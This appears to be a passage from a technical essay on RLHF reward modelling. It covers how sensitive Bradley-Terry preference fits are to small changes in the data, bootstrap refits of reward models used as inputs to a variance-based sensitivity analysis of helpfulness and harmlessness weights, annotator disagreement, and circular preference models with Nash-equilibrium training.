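*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to people's votes. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena data changed which model came first. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The method estimates how much each vote affects the difference between two scores, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores exactly to confirm the change. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

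This finding is about rankings and does not carry over directly to reward gaps. The top two models had almost equal scores, so a tiny change could reverse their order, but a reward gap of 2 is far from reversing. If labellers have compared the refusal and the answer 1,000 times, removing one vote for the answer raises that gap by less than 0.01. The finding becomes relevant when beta is so small that the policy nearly always gives the higher-scoring response, because the order of the scores then matters more than their size. Removing the votes that most affect the ranking is also a harsher test than randomly sampling labels. For random noise, Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

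Strong preferences also make a preference model's predictions sensitive to small changes in the data. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options where the data compare the first with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. Suppose the first beats the second 98.01% of the time and the second beats the third 2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that the first beats the third 50% of the time. Raising 98.01% to 99.99% raises that prediction to 99.5%. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) This happens because, near 100%, a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in score. Scores are also harder to estimate in that range. With one hundred comparisons, the standard error of the estimated score difference is 0.31 when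 the true difference is 2 (an 88% win rate), but about 1 when one option wins 99% of the time.

This is awkward for safety, where labellers are often nearly unanimous. It also suggests that the developer should check most carefully the unlabelled comparisons whose preferences the reward model infers from comparisons where labellers nearly all agreed.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested trained policies. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. They kept one preference at 99%, varied another from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and left out the third comparison. They trained three models at each setting and asked each model 200 times which animal it preferred. After a modest change in the data, the models sometimes went from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it, so small changes in preference data can have large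 effects on a trained policy. But the Bradley-Terry formula did not reliably predict where these large changes would occur. Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute the unpredicted ones to existing biases in the model and difficulties in training.

### Treating the reward model as an input

A developer can refit the reward models several times and vary which refit is used along with the weights to measure the part of the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample of labels.

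1. Draw annotators at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, and keep all of each person's comparisons together. If the data don't identify annotators, draw comparisons instead, which will usually understate the uncertainty because one person's labels share that person's habits.
2. Refit the reward models to the new sample. If the same people labelled helpfulness and harmlessness, use the same draw for both, so that errors common to the two rewards stay together.
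3. Leave the scores in their original units, or apply whatever normalisation the real training will use. Rescaling each refit separately for convenience would hide part of the difference between them.
4. Repeat until there are perhaps eight refits. Assign them to the planned training runs so that each refit appears with a wide spread of weights.
5. Train the policies and compute the indices with the refit as one more input, independent of the weights.

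In the running example, let the refits give a harmlessness gap $d$ of 1 or 3 with equal chance. The log-odds of refusal are now $d\,w_s - w_h$. The gap has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and each weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, so the contributions to the variance are

$$
\begin{aligned}
w_s \text{ alone:} &\quad 2^2 \times 0.25 = 1 \\
\text{reward model alone:} &\quad 1^2 \times 1 = 1 \\
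\text{interaction of the two:} &\quad 1 \times 0.25 = 0.25 \\
w_h \text{ alone:} &\quad 0.25
\end{aligned}
$$

| | Gap known to be 2 | Gap of 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the log-odds | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| $w_s$ alone | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| $w_h$ alone | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reward model alone | – | 0.40 |
| $w_s$ with reward model | – | 0.10 |

The two weights contribute exactly as much variance as before, but their shares halve because the total has doubled. Either settling the harmlessness weight or learning the true gap would now remove 40% of the variance on average, so the developer has reason to compare the cost of another survey about weights with the cost of more labels. The interaction is unavoidable because training multiplies the weight by the score, so an error in one matters more when the other is large. The shares are similar for the refusal rate instead of the log-odds, with 0.40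 each for $w_s$ and the reward model, 0.15 for $w_h$ and 0.05 for all the interactions combined.

A gap of 1 or 3 is a lot of uncertainty, about as much as ten comparisons of the pair would leave. With 100 comparisons, the reward model alone would account for 7% of the variance, and $w_s$ for 73%.

If the developer normalises each refitted harmlessness reward by dividing it by its standard deviation under the reference policy, the gap in this two-action example is 2 whatever the labels were, and the reward model's share drops to zero. Normalising makes the policy itself more predictable, but as usual it ignores how decisive the labellers were. With many prompts, however, it removes errors in the overall scale but leaves errors about particular prompts.

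The developer doesn't need to train a policy for every refit at first. She can reweight a trained policy's responses for refitted rewards $r'_i$ just as she would for new weights, with $\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i \big[r'_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y)\big]$ in the exponent. The method has the same weaknesses here, but it can identify the refits that differ most before she trains new policies.

Eight refits give only a rough measure of the spread between reward models, however many policies she trains with them. If their effects are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from two thirds of the estimate to twice it. She should also fit the original data once or twice more with a new random seed, since some of the difference between refits comes from the fitting rather than the labels.

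### What resampling cannot find

Every refit uses the same kind of labels and the same preference model, so an error shared by all the refits doesn't appear as variance. If labellers click the wrong button one time in ten, the refits cluster around 1.42. If half of the people have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 3, the refits cluster around 1.67, and with enough annotators the reward model's index is close to zero even though they disagree sharply. If preferences are circular and nobody compared the refusal with the full answer, the refits cluster around 2. A low index for the reward model therefore means that more labels of the same kind would change little, but the scores could still be wrong.

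To see the effect of these errors, the developer has to change something that resampling holds fixed. She can train one reward model on majority votes and another on every label, include and exclude inconsistent annotators, collect some labels with a second wording, or add the missing comparisons. She can treat each choice as another input to the analysis, with a few possible values, but she must then give each value a probability and rarely has data to base it on. It may be more honest to leave the probabilities out and report the weights' shares under each choice. If $w_s$ ranks first under every choice, she can act on that without deciding which reward model is correct.

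### Separate analyses or a different preference model

Disagreement between groups changes what the reward model's share of 0.40 means. The arithmetic for a gap of 1 or 3 is the same whether the developer doesn't know the gap or knows that half of the people have each one. If she doesn't know the gap, the share measures what she could gain from better labels. If she knows that people differ, she has nothing to learn, because both gaps are correct for the people who hold them, and the share measures how much depends on whose preferences she uses.

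Analyzing each group separately avoids mixing the two. The group with a gap of 1 has shares of 0.50 and 0.50, and the group with a gap of 3 has shares of 0.90 and 0.10. A weight is still an exchange rate, but only within one group's scores. Before helpfulness is counted, a harmlessness weight of 1 puts the log-odds of refusal three times as far from zero in one group as in the other, so equal weights do not treat the groups alike. The developer also has fewer labels for each group and needs to know which group each annotator belongs to. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. If the developer releases only one model, somebody still has to choose between the groups or combine them.

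Zhang and colleagues use a single reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It was better than chance at identifying response pairs that seriously divided people, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it was no less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. A weight would then multiply the mean score. The developer could also penalise responses on which people are likely to disagree, but this would add another uncertain weight.

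The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues also keeps a single score, but fits it so that the response a person chose gets the higher score as often as possible, regardless of the size of the gap. If people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, it recovers the average person's ranking of the responses. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not fix the example with groups of 70% and 30%, because the preferences there are not symmetric and a bare majority of choices still favours the wrong option. It also recovers scores only up to an unknown scale, so a weight of 1 no longer has a fixed meaning, and the developer would have to set the scale another way before choosing a range for the weight.

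Only a more general preference model can represent a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add two parts to get the log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$:

$$C_1\,(r_i - r_j) + C_2\, v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The first part is an ordinary difference of scores. In the second, each response has a list of numbers $v$, and the matrix $W$ makes the sign reverse when the two responses are swapped. This lets the model represent a circle in which response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the balance between the parts, so a sensitivity analysis would have to vary them too. With a small base model, the preference model was 1.23 points more accurate than the baselines on RewardBench 2, and policies trained with it won more comparisons than earlier methods on two public benchmarks. However, the best policy results combine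 the new preference model with a new training method, and a higher win rate does not show that the human labels contained circles.

Because there is no single score to maximise, training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. This changes what a reward weight does. In this example, the circular harmlessness preferences above each have log-odds of 1, and helpfulness scores the refusal 0, the partial answer 0.5 and the full answer 1. If we add the two sets of log-odds with a harmlessness weight of 1 and no penalty for departing from the reference policy, the equilibrium policy is as follows.

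| Helpfulness weight | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 1.9 | 3% | 95% | 3% |
| Above 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Raising the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1.9 makes the most helpful response rarer and leaves average helpfulness at exactly 0.5. Just above 2, the policy switches entirely to full answers. The Sobol indices are still well defined, because computing them requires only an output for each setting of the weights. But harmlessness is no longer measured in points, so the developer could not ask experts how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. She would have to choose a range for the weight by observing how trained policies behave.
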